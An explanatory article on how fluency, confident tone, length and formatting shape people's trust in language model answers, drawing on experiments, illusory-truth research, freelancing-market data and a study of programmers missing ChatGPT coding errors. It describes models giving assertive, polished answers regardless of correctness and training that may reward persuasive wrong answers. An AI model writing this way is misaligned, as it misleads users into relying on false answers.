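# How fluency, confidence and conversational style shape trust in language models

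## What does it mean to trust an answer for its style?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it can hold a conversation, as ChatGPT does. Its answers usually read smoothly whether or not they are correct. A reader who does not know the answer and does not look it up elsewhere can judge it by little except how it reads and looks. Many people are in that position. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they trust language models at least somewhat for information on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health.

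Take a question that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, put to participants in an experiment: which has the higher percentage of water, the lungs or the skin? The correct answer is the lungs. Here are two invented answers, both wrong:

- "I'm not sure, but it might be the skin."
- "Of the two, the **skin** unquestionably contains the higher percentage of water."

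Both answers name the same wrong organ. The first contains a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt. The second is assertive, meaning that it sounds certain regardless of how likely the model is to be right. A reader who doubts the first answer but accepts the second is responding to the style.

A reader who trusts an answer for its style may be acting reasonably. When a colleague says "I'm not sure, but", the phrase usually gives honest information about what the colleague knows. If a model hedged mostly when it was likely to be wrong, its tone would deserve the same attention. Tone becomes a poor guide when it has little to do with accuracy. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this is often the case with language models, which default to confident, fluent prose and cannot reliably express uncertainty,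 so users confuse polish with reliability.

### Presentation features and where they come from

A presentation feature is any property of an answer that can change while its factual content stays the same. Experiments have covered length, fluency (how smoothly the text reads) and tone, which runs from heavily hedged to fully assertive. They have also covered visible reasoning, the intermediate text that some models produce before the final answer, which an interface can show in full, in summary or not at all. Other features are formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points; citations, which are references or links attached to claims; and the manner of display, which includes how long the user waits and whether the text appears piece by piece or all at once. The last is persona, the character that the answer projects, such as warm and chatty or businesslike.

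Some of these features fit the definition better than others. Bold type fits well because it adds no facts, but a longer answer nearly always makes more claims, visible reasoning contains steps that can themselves be wrong, and a citation gives the reader something to check. For length, reasoning and citations, the interesting question is whether their mere presence raises trust. For example, a link might raise trust in readers who never open it, or three paragraphs of reasoning might raise trust regardless of what they contain.

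Much of a model's style comes from its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developers then adjust the model to produce more of what people rated highly. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the raters checked the facts.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters preferred some wrong answers because the answers read well, the reward model will tend to give high scores to that way of writing.

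A preference arena is a public website that collects similar judgments. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. A vote records which answer the visitor liked, and the visitor may not know which one was true.

Language models nearly always add supporting detail to their answers. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because models are trained on the preferences of people, who tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations.

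### Stated trust, perceived reliability and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers several things that researchers measure separately. Trust itself is an attitude. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition: a person who trusts an agent expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Researchers mostly measure this attitude with questionnaires, so they are measuring stated trust. Perceived reliability is a reader's narrower judgment of how likely an answer is to be correct.

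Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an answer, such as submitting it in a quiz, pasting the code or taking the pill. Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as overreliance when people delegate a task they shouldn't, but experiments with right and wrong answers measure overreliance in the narrower sense of acting on a wrong answer.

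People may rely on a model much more than their stated trust in it would suggest. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows which claims in a model's answer have support in the research literature. Users reported less trust in the model with this interface than with an ordinary one, a medium-sized effect, but their reliance did not change significantly. That study had only 26 participants and could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. People also have reasons besides trust to rely on a system. It may save them time or effort, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, or they may have no better source.

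What people mean by "I trust it" also depends on the stakes, and a single questionnaire score doesn't capture that difference. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use. One participant said they trusted the information fully when an error would not matter, and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

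None of these measures alone shows whether a reader trusts the right answers. That requires measuring discernment, which is how much more a reader trusts correct answers than incorrect ones. If trust means accepting an answer, discernment is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of incorrect answers accepted. A reader who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, while a reader who accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one scores 100 percentage points.

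In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, a discernment of about 38 points. The setting was favourable to discernment because participants could read the underlying evidence on the same screen, and most did.

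Discernment can be measured with ratings as well as decisions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compares people's accuracy ratings for a system's genuine answers with their ratings for its hallucinations (false content presented as fact). People rated the genuine answers as more accurate, and the gap was about the same whether or not the system sometimes refused to answer.

Discernment is also distinct from the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

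Many published measures cannot show whether a change is in how well people tell right answers from wrong ones or in how readily they accept answers overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, regardless of whether it was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of participants' final decisions, which can rise just because people defer more often to an accurate system.

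### How experiments isolate style

Records of real conversations do not settle whether users trust an answer for its style. They show what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they reveal little about users' private beliefs and later decisions. The tone, length and accuracy of a model's answers also vary together, so a user who believed a long, confident answer may have believed it for any of these reasons.

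Experimenters isolate the effect of style by holding the content fixed. They pick questions with known answers and write one correct and one incorrect answer to each. Then they write each answer in two styles that state the same facts, for instance with and without a hedge, and assign the versions to participants at random. Comparing the styles among correct answers shows how style affects justified trust, and comparing them among wrong answers shows how it affects overreliance. An experiment that used only wrong answers could show that assertive prose misleads people, but not whether it also helps them accept what is true.

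Kim and colleagues used a larger version of this design, in which 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from a fictional language model named Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources, so each participant saw all eight combinations. To give correct and incorrect explanations a similar structure, they used the same wording each time to ask ChatGPT for a one-paragraph justification of the answer. They made the short versions by deleting the explanation. Because an explanation adds claims, this comparison tests the effect of including one together with the effect of its content.

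The absolute level of discernment in such a study depends heavily on the questions. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people would need the model's help to answer, so they tried 32 on a pilot group and kept 12 that fewer than half of the group got right. In the main experiment, when answers came with no explanation or source, participants agreed with 67.2% of Theta's correct answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones, a discernment of minus 11 points. This is probably because Theta's errors often matched what people already believed. It is therefore safer to compare two styles on the same questions than to rely on the absolute level.

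A related problem is that a person may agree with an answer because they already held that view. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for the participant's own decision first, then showed the advice and allowed a revision. Researchers can then see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. This design is somewhat less realistic, because people often turn to a chatbot before they have formed a view.

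Less strict designs can let the content vary along with the style. Akpinar and colleagues gave readers with machine-learning expertise three abstracts of the same research paper: the original, one that a model wrote from the full paper, and one that a model edited from the original. This is close to how people encounter such text, but the model can change the facts as well as the prose, so a difference in ratings could come from either.

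The strict design also has limits. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay participants or crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their own work. They may rely on style more than an expert would, or more than they would with their own money at risk. The effect sizes from these studies are evidence that a feature can matter, but how much it matters in daily life remains uncertain.

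### Why more trust can help or hurt

Suppose an experiment of this kind compares two styles and gets the following invented results. Readers accept 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong answers in style A, and 85% of correct answers and 55% of wrong answers in style B. A reader makes a right decision by accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
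| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 55% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 30 points |
| Right decisions per 100 answers, if the model is right 90% of the time | 69 | 81 |
| Right decisions per 100 answers, if the model is right 20% of the time | 62 | 53 |

Readers accept both correct and wrong answers 15 percentage points more often in style B than in style A, but they are no better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, readers of style A make 69 right decisions per 100 answers, accepting 63 correct answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Readers of style B make 81, accepting 76.5 correct answers and rejecting 4.5 wrong ones. If the model is right only 20% of the time, readers of style A make 62 right decisions (14 acceptances and 48 rejections), while readers of style B make 53 (17 acceptances and 36 rejections).

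Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are correct. If a style raises acceptance of correct and wrong answers by the same amount *d*, the share of right decisions changes by *d* × (2*p* − 1). That share rises when the model is right more than half the time and falls when it is right less than half the time. Both can happen with the same model if it is usually right about common facts and usually wrong about obscure ones.

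Counting decisions also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often false. At 90% accuracy, style B prevents readers from rejecting 13.5 correct answers but leads them to accept 1.5 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as it might with the dose of a medicine, style B is worse even at this accuracy. So to judge whether a feature that raises trust helps or harms readers, one also needs to know how often the model is right, how the feature affected discernment and how much harm each kind of error does.

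A real experiment had results much like those of the invented one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs alone and one based on the car's specifications, each with an explanation. The study varied how much advice people saw but not its prose style. Participants who saw the fuller display followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The drop in overriding is less certain, because the differences on wrong advice across the study's four conditions were not statistically significant. Discernment, the gap between how often people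 followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, barely moved, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. Right decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because following the system more often improves results when it is usually right. If people had behaved the same way with a system that was right on only 25% of the listings, the fuller display would have lowered their right decisions from about 50% to about 46%.

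## Why does text that is easy to read seem more likely to be true?

Some sentences are easier to read than others, and readers feel the difference even if they never think about it. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency. They suspected that people use it as a clue to whether a statement is true long before anyone could chat with a language model. If people do, a model that writes smoothly about everything will seem more reliable than it is on the questions it gets wrong.

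### From ease to belief

The usual explanation has four steps. Take the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" and a reader who has never heard of Osorno.

1. The reader gets through the sentence easily. The type may be clear, the words may be familiar, or the reader may have seen the sentence before. On a screen, the pace at which text appears may also affect how comfortable it is to read.
2. The reader feels this ease.
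3. The reader doesn't notice where the ease came from.
4. The reader credits it to the claim, so the sentence seems more likely to be true.

The third step is essential because someone who thinks "this is easy to read because the print is large" has no reason to believe the sentence more. In this account, the feeling of ease is a reaction to one's own thinking. According to *Illusory implications*, a paper on how chance exposure to ideas can create beliefs, people respond to the experience of processing a thought as well as to its content, and they tend to judge things more favourably when those things are easy to think about.

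Readers use the fluency heuristic when they treat how easy a text feels to read as a sign of its truth or quality. Memory researchers use the same name for a narrower rule of thumb based on how easily something comes to mind.

### Repetition

The oldest evidence comes from repeated statements. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible but obscure enough that most college students would not know the answer. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one.

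Ratings of the repeated statements rose over the sessions, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. Repetition made people more likely to believe what they read. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

Many later experiments found the same effect. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies published up to 2006 and measured the effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations (a unit based on how much ratings usually vary) from the first encounter to the second. Within the same session, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.53 standard deviations.

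Those figures may be somewhat high, because experiments that worked are easier to publish. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found fewer small studies with weak or negative results than expected, which is a sign of this problem. After a statistical correction, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which is small by the usual conventions but well supported. Earlier work that they review found the effect even in people who knew the relevant facts and in people with an incentive to be accurate, though it was less reliable for extremely implausible statements.

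The effect of repetition is less clear evidence about fluency, because repeating a statement does more than make it easier to read. Ye and colleagues describe a second explanation, the referential theory, in which a statement seems true when the things it mentions fit together in memory. Reading "Osorno is in Chile" links Osorno to Chile in the reader's mind, and that link is already there when they read the statement again. The two explanations can both be right. But if links in memory cause much of the effect, we can infer less from it about well-written prose, since readers have no such links for a smooth sentence about an unfamiliar subject.

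### Legibility

Researchers can separate ease of reading from memory by changing only how a statement looks. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in colours that were easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue).

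Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as guessing would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. The colour of a sentence is not evidence for what it says about Chilean geography, so this is a purer test of the four steps than repetition is. However, the effect was much smaller than that of repetition, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments that varied the colour contrast of statements. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements true more often. After pooling their results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast on judged truth may be less robust than researchers had thought.

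Repetition reliably makes statements seem more true, but fluency may be only part of the reason. Changing the colour contrast of text isolates fluency better, but its effect on how true the text seems is small and uncertain.

Ease of reading may also matter mainly by comparison with other text. A 2009 study reported that the truth effect appeared only when people saw fluent and disfluent statements mixed together. If so, fluency might do little to make any one answer more believable when a chatbot's answers all read equally well. It could still help when a user compares the chatbot's answer with something harder to read, such as a clumsily written forum post.

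### When ease is a sensible clue

The fluency heuristic can be reasonable. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) proposes that people rely on ease because they have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. This is plausible for familiar statements, because people who know a subject will keep repeating the same correct answer, while mistakes can differ from person to person. A statement that feels familiar therefore has a better than average chance of being right.

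If people learn from experience that easy statements tend to be true, they should also be able to learn the opposite. One of the paper's three experiments reversed the usual effect by changing the relationship between fluency and truth in a training phase. In another, participants learned that statements made easy to read by colour contrast tended to be false, and they then applied this to statements that were easy because they had seen them before.

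Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found instead that what people learned from colour contrast did not carry over to repetition, and that the link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the training itself used repetition. So experience can change what readers take ease to mean, but it is uncertain how far a lesson about one kind of ease extends to another. To learn such a lesson, chatbot users would also need to know which smooth answers were wrong, which they often aren't told.

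### Why good prose used to carry information

A second argument for trusting fluent text is that readers could once treat polish as an imperfect sign of the writer's competence. Before generative AI, polished prose usually took education and editing to produce, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"*.

The argument comes from signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence applied to job markets in 1973. An employer can't directly see how able an applicant is, but can see something the applicant has produced, such as a careful letter. The letter is evidence of ability if writing it takes able applicants less effort than others. Anyone could improve their chances by working harder on the letter, but only able applicants find it worthwhile, so a good letter tends to come from an able applicant. This works even if the employer learns nothing from the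 letter's content.

Polished text stops being evidence that a writer knows the subject when ignorant writers can produce it just as easily. Suppose half of all writers know their subject, and 80% of them write polished text, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 100 writers, 40 knowledgeable and 10 ignorant ones do so, which means a polished text has an 80% chance of coming from someone who knows the subject. If a tool then lets 95% of both groups write polished text, that chance falls to 50%, the same chance a reader would have assumed before reading it.

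Reading a polished text multiplies the odds that its writer is knowledgeable by a ratio, which is the share of knowledgeable writers who write well divided by the share of ignorant writers who do. In the example, the ratio falls from 4 to 1 because both groups become equally likely to write well, so polish is no longer evidence of knowledge. The same would be true if only 5% of each group wrote well.

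### What happened to written job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the argument with records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote proposals for them. Employers could not see who had used it.

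Galdin and Silbert measured the quality of a proposal by having a language model grade it on nine criteria. Five concerned how closely the proposal fitted the job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task. The other four were general criteria, namely whether the proposal mentioned the necessary skills, gave evidence of experience, used clear and mostly grammatical English, and had a professional tone. The score gave double weight to fit, and a proposal that the worker had copied almost unchanged from an earlier application got no credit for fit.

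Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer higher-scoring proposals, because the workers who wrote them tended to have spent longer on the application and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

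By the spring and summer of 2024, most of this no longer held. A proposal one standard deviation better was worth about $15, and its score no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that workers had spent more time on scored lower. The old signal was vulnerable because, before ChatGPT, the average worker had spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and replying.

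Galdin and Silbert then estimated an economic model from the older data and simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation is a hypothetical extreme, since real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same website in the months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a cover letter matched those in the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell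 which letters had been written with it. The correlation between replies and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs, rose by 22%.

However, Cui and colleagues found no evidence that overall hiring or job completion had changed, although they call that result preliminary. Employers may have made up for the lost signal by relying on work histories, which would have put newcomers who had none at a disadvantage.

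Both studies support the argument that writing is informative when it takes effort, but they give much less support to the idea that employers had been rewarding polish. In the data from before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert found no statistically significant willingness to pay for the four general criteria, which include clear English and a professional tone. Employers would pay more when a proposal showed that the freelancer had read their job post. A freelancer could polish one proposal and paste it into every application, so polish was weak evidence of the effort put into any one of them.

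Employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to well-tailored proposals soon after ChatGPT appeared, although Zhang and colleagues argue that readers still trust fluent text as if it were hard to produce. Cui and colleagues found that the change was larger among employers who had hired in the same field in the previous three months. Those employers had money at stake and saw many applications side by side, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash sees one answer and may never learn whether it was right.

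### Does any of this apply to a model's prose?

The costly-signal argument is the one that applies most directly to language models. A model can write a polished false sentence as easily as a polished true one, so its smooth prose gives readers little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even though such prose might once have suggested a knowledgeable author.

The classic experiments on legibility and repetition give only indirect evidence about whether smooth prose makes a chatbot's answers more believable. A chatbot normally shows correct and incorrect answers in the same type, so legibility doesn't distinguish them. Repetition is closer to real use, because a model may state the same claim several times in a conversation or repeat a misconception that the user has met many times elsewhere. Such earlier exposure could be one reason why participants in the experiment by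 Kim and colleagues accepted so many wrong answers that matched what people already believed. But in both cases the claim itself is familiar, and it would still be familiar if it were written clumsily.

Wording is a third source of ease. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that needlessly complex words lowered readers' judgments of the author. This fits the fluency account, because long and unusual words are harder to read, so a model that writes in a learned style may be less fluent. But the finding concerns judgments of the author, and a reader can think poorly of a writer's style and still believe the facts.

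Most experiments with generated text have not tested whether being easy to read makes it seem true. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, readers with no other signal did not tell fluent fabrications from true summaries, but both were equally polished, so the result can't show that polish caused the belief. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers which of two passages was easier to read and which a person had written, but not whether either was true. Participants began with mistaken ideas about how readable AI text is, and those who got immediate feedback became better at identifying it. This is some evidence that readers can revise what they infer from style, at least when someone tells them the right answer after every attempt.

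None of these experiments varied how smooth a model's prose was while keeping its claims the same. The edited abstracts that Akpinar and colleagues showed to experts came closer, but the editing could also change the facts. A direct test would show readers the same claims in smooth and awkward wording, and check that they found the smooth version easier to read. Smooth prose might even help readers tell true claims from false ones, because a reader who struggles to work out what a sentence claims may not notice that it is false.

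### Would harder text make readers more careful?

If people read easy text less critically, making text harder to read might make them more careful. Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems appeared in a font that was hard to read. The idea appeals to anyone who wants chatbot users to slow down, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that the finding has been difficult to replicate, citing work by Thompson and colleagues as an example.

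The same paper raises a problem with both teams' measure of success, the share of correct responses. If most of the conclusions on the test were invalid, a difficult font could increase that share by making people more suspicious, without improving their reasoning.

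## Why did programmers prefer ChatGPT answers that were wrong?

Programmers can check a chatbot's answers more easily than most readers can, because they can often run the code, but they still miss errors. An early study of this, *Who Answers It Better?* by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The ChatGPT answers came from the free version of the time, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the study's error rates describe a model that is long out of date.

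When 12 programmers compared human answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred the human ones overall, choosing them 65% of the time. But when they chose ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases.

### How often ChatGPT was wrong

Kabir and colleagues first measured how accurate ChatGPT was. They sorted Stack Overflow questions by popularity (the most viewed 10%, the middle and the least viewed 10%), by whether they predated ChatGPT's release, and by type (conceptual, how-to or debugging). They drew 517 questions with accepted human answers, in similar numbers from each group. Then they pasted each question into ChatGPT and kept its first reply.

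Two of the researchers labelled the replies sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted answers, official documentation and tutorials. They practised on shared batches and revised their labels until they agreed closely, then split the remaining replies between them. The labelling took about 216 hours. A reply counted as correct only if none of its sentences contained an error.

By this strict standard, 52% of the replies were wrong. Conceptual errors appeared in 54% of the wrong replies, usually because ChatGPT had misread the question. Factual errors appeared in 36%, code errors in 28% and misused terms in 12%. Some replies had several kinds of error.

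Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer usually reports as soon as someone tries to run the program. Most of the rest were faulty logic (48%) or library functions that were misused or invented (39%). The code therefore tended to look right even when it did the wrong thing.

The replies were also wordy, with 77% containing redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. They averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the human answers. About 65% were comprehensive, addressing every part of the question and of the solution. That share was nearly the same for popular and unpopular questions, although the error rate rose from 45% on the most viewed questions to 58% on the least viewed. Readers who took thoroughness as a sign of accuracy therefore couldn't have used it to tell that ChatGPT was less reliable on less popular questions.

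To describe the style of the replies, the researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to another 2,000 questions. They used software that counts words in categories such as tentativeness ("perhaps") and certainty ("always"), and found that ChatGPT's language was more formal and analytical than the language in the human answers. For 13.9% of the questions, a program that classifies sentiment rated ChatGPT's answer positive and the human answer neutral or negative. It rated only two ChatGPT answers negative when the human answer was not.

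### A wrong answer about a crashing program

One example in the paper concerns a beginner's program in the language C++. The program holds a list of ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9. It repeatedly asks the user for a position and a new value, and it should stop if the position is outside the list. Instead it crashes. These are the two tests that matter, where `i` is the position and `||` means "or":

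```
if (i >= 0 || i < 10)  { store the new value at position i }
if (i < 0 || i >= 10)  { print "Index out of range. Exit." and stop }
```

The fault is in the first test, which always passes because every number is either at least 0 or less than 10. If the user enters 12, the program tries to store a value outside the list, which can crash it before it reaches the second test. The human answer correctly replaced `||` with `&&` ("and") in the first test. The program would then skip the first step for position 12 and stop at the second, as its author intended.

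ChatGPT's answer recommended the same replacement in the wrong place. According to the answer, the second test always passed and should be changed to `i < 0 && i >= 10`. No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the program would never stop and would still write outside the list. The answer's last sentence described the new condition as "not possible" but didn't identify this as a problem.

A hurried reader could easily accept this answer because it names a specific line, explains what is supposedly wrong with it and supplies a corrected version that uses the right symbol. The reader has to try a number in both tests or run the program to see the mistake.

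### What the 12 programmers did

Kabir and colleagues recruited seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer for the user study. The researchers picked eight of the 517 questions at random. ChatGPT had answered five of these wrongly and three correctly.

For each question, participants saw a human answer and a ChatGPT answer in random order, unlabeled and with the same fonts and code style. They rated each answer, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. Each participant completed about five questions in 20 minutes, for a total of 56 comparisons.

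| Average rating out of 5 | Human answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in comprehensiveness is not. So participants noticed that the human answers were better on average, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time.

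Participants caught errors when they were obvious, but often missed an error, or underrated its seriousness, when finding it required running the code or reading documentation. Still, two participants accepted and preferred an answer even though its error was obvious.

In interviews afterwards, ten of the 12 said they had looked for errors by reading the answer and judging whether its reasoning made sense. Seven said they had looked up unfamiliar terms and ideas, and four said they had compared the two answers. None described running the code, although the rules allowed it. Judging the reasoning by reading doesn't work well for an answer like the one about the C++ program, because the explanation is orderly and the mistake is in what the code would do.

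When asked why they had missed errors, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Ten participants named correctness as a reason for preferring one answer to another, eight named qualities such as concision and completeness, and six named the style of the language. Of those six, four liked ChatGPT's structured and polite manner and two liked the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT's writing, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

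### Was style the reason?

Kabir and colleagues conclude that a polite, thorough, textbook-like style misleads users into thinking wrong answers are right. Their data are consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it.

The 77% figure is not evidence that participants were drawn to wrong answers in particular. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so a person who chose among its answers without regard to accuracy would pick a wrong one about 62% of the time, assuming that participants spent their time evenly across the questions. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in only about 20 of the 56 comparisons, so the gap between 62% and 77% amounts to about three choices, which could easily be chance. (The exact counts are unclear because some of the published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 56.)

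Preferring a wrong answer was also not always a mistake. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a single false sentence, and a programmer might learn more from a long explanation with a small error than from a short reply with none. The 39% figure is more direct evidence of misplaced belief, because it measures whether participants recognised errors. But it covers only wrong answers, so it does not show how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

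The larger problem is that ChatGPT's answers differed from the human answers in length, politeness, structure and content all at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of polish from that of a fuller explanation. Although the source was hidden, participants identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, often from its formal language and length, so their opinions of ChatGPT may have affected their choices.

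Some of the reasons participants gave fit poorly with the other results. Several credited ChatGPT's thoroughness, yet the group did not rate its answers as significantly more comprehensive. Five said that the look of an answer had influenced them, although the researchers had standardised the visual style. Half blamed a lack of expertise, but there was no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, though the sample could have been too small to detect one.

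### How programmers judge generated code now

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program has done its job. Participants saw a function that worked as intended and an assertion about its result, and they judged whether the assertion was correct. A language model had written one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of the 26 functions.

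Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 23 percentage points. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 for both kinds of judgment. In the hardest case, the function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion would reject a correct result if an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

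Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that experience with programming, Python or language models improved accuracy. This agrees with the earlier study's test of expertise and is based on many more participants.

The experiment also varied the comments explaining the assertions. Some assertions had no comment, some had an accurate one, and others had one that was wrong, too strict or incomplete. An incomplete comment might say that the result contains the shared items in order, but omit that each must appear only once.

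No kind of comment made participants significantly more accurate than having no comments. They were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% without comments, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones, though the result only narrowly reached significance. Yet they felt more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A plausible explanation can therefore raise confidence without improving judgment. The comments differed in content as well as wording, so the effect can't be attributed to style alone.

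*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) reports a similar gap between how clear an explanation feels and how much it helps. In an online experiment, programmers worked on faulty Python code with either the standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. They found the rewritten messages more readable and less mentally demanding, but were not reliably better at fixing the code with them. The experiment tested how useful the messages were, not whether programmers believed false ones.

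### What survives the rise in accuracy?

The 52% error rate is for GPT-3.5. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4, the next model, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Progress on some other tasks has been much larger. *Debugging Without Error Messages* (2025) cites earlier work in which an early coding model explained programming errors correctly in 48% of cases, and later work in which models such as GPT-4 did so in as much as 99%. Explaining an error message is a narrower task than answering a Stack Overflow question, so these figures do not show how often a current model would get the original 517 questions wrong.

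The finding that programmers overlook many errors has held up better, reappearing in the experiment on assertions, which had seven times as many participants. But those assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is recent evidence about programmers rather than about the mistakes current models make. Newer models may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

Developers report that plausible errors are still common. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) says 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 45% for that complaint and 66% for a related one about time spent on fixes, so one of the two accounts has probably swapped the figures. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are volunteers rather than a random sample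 of developers.

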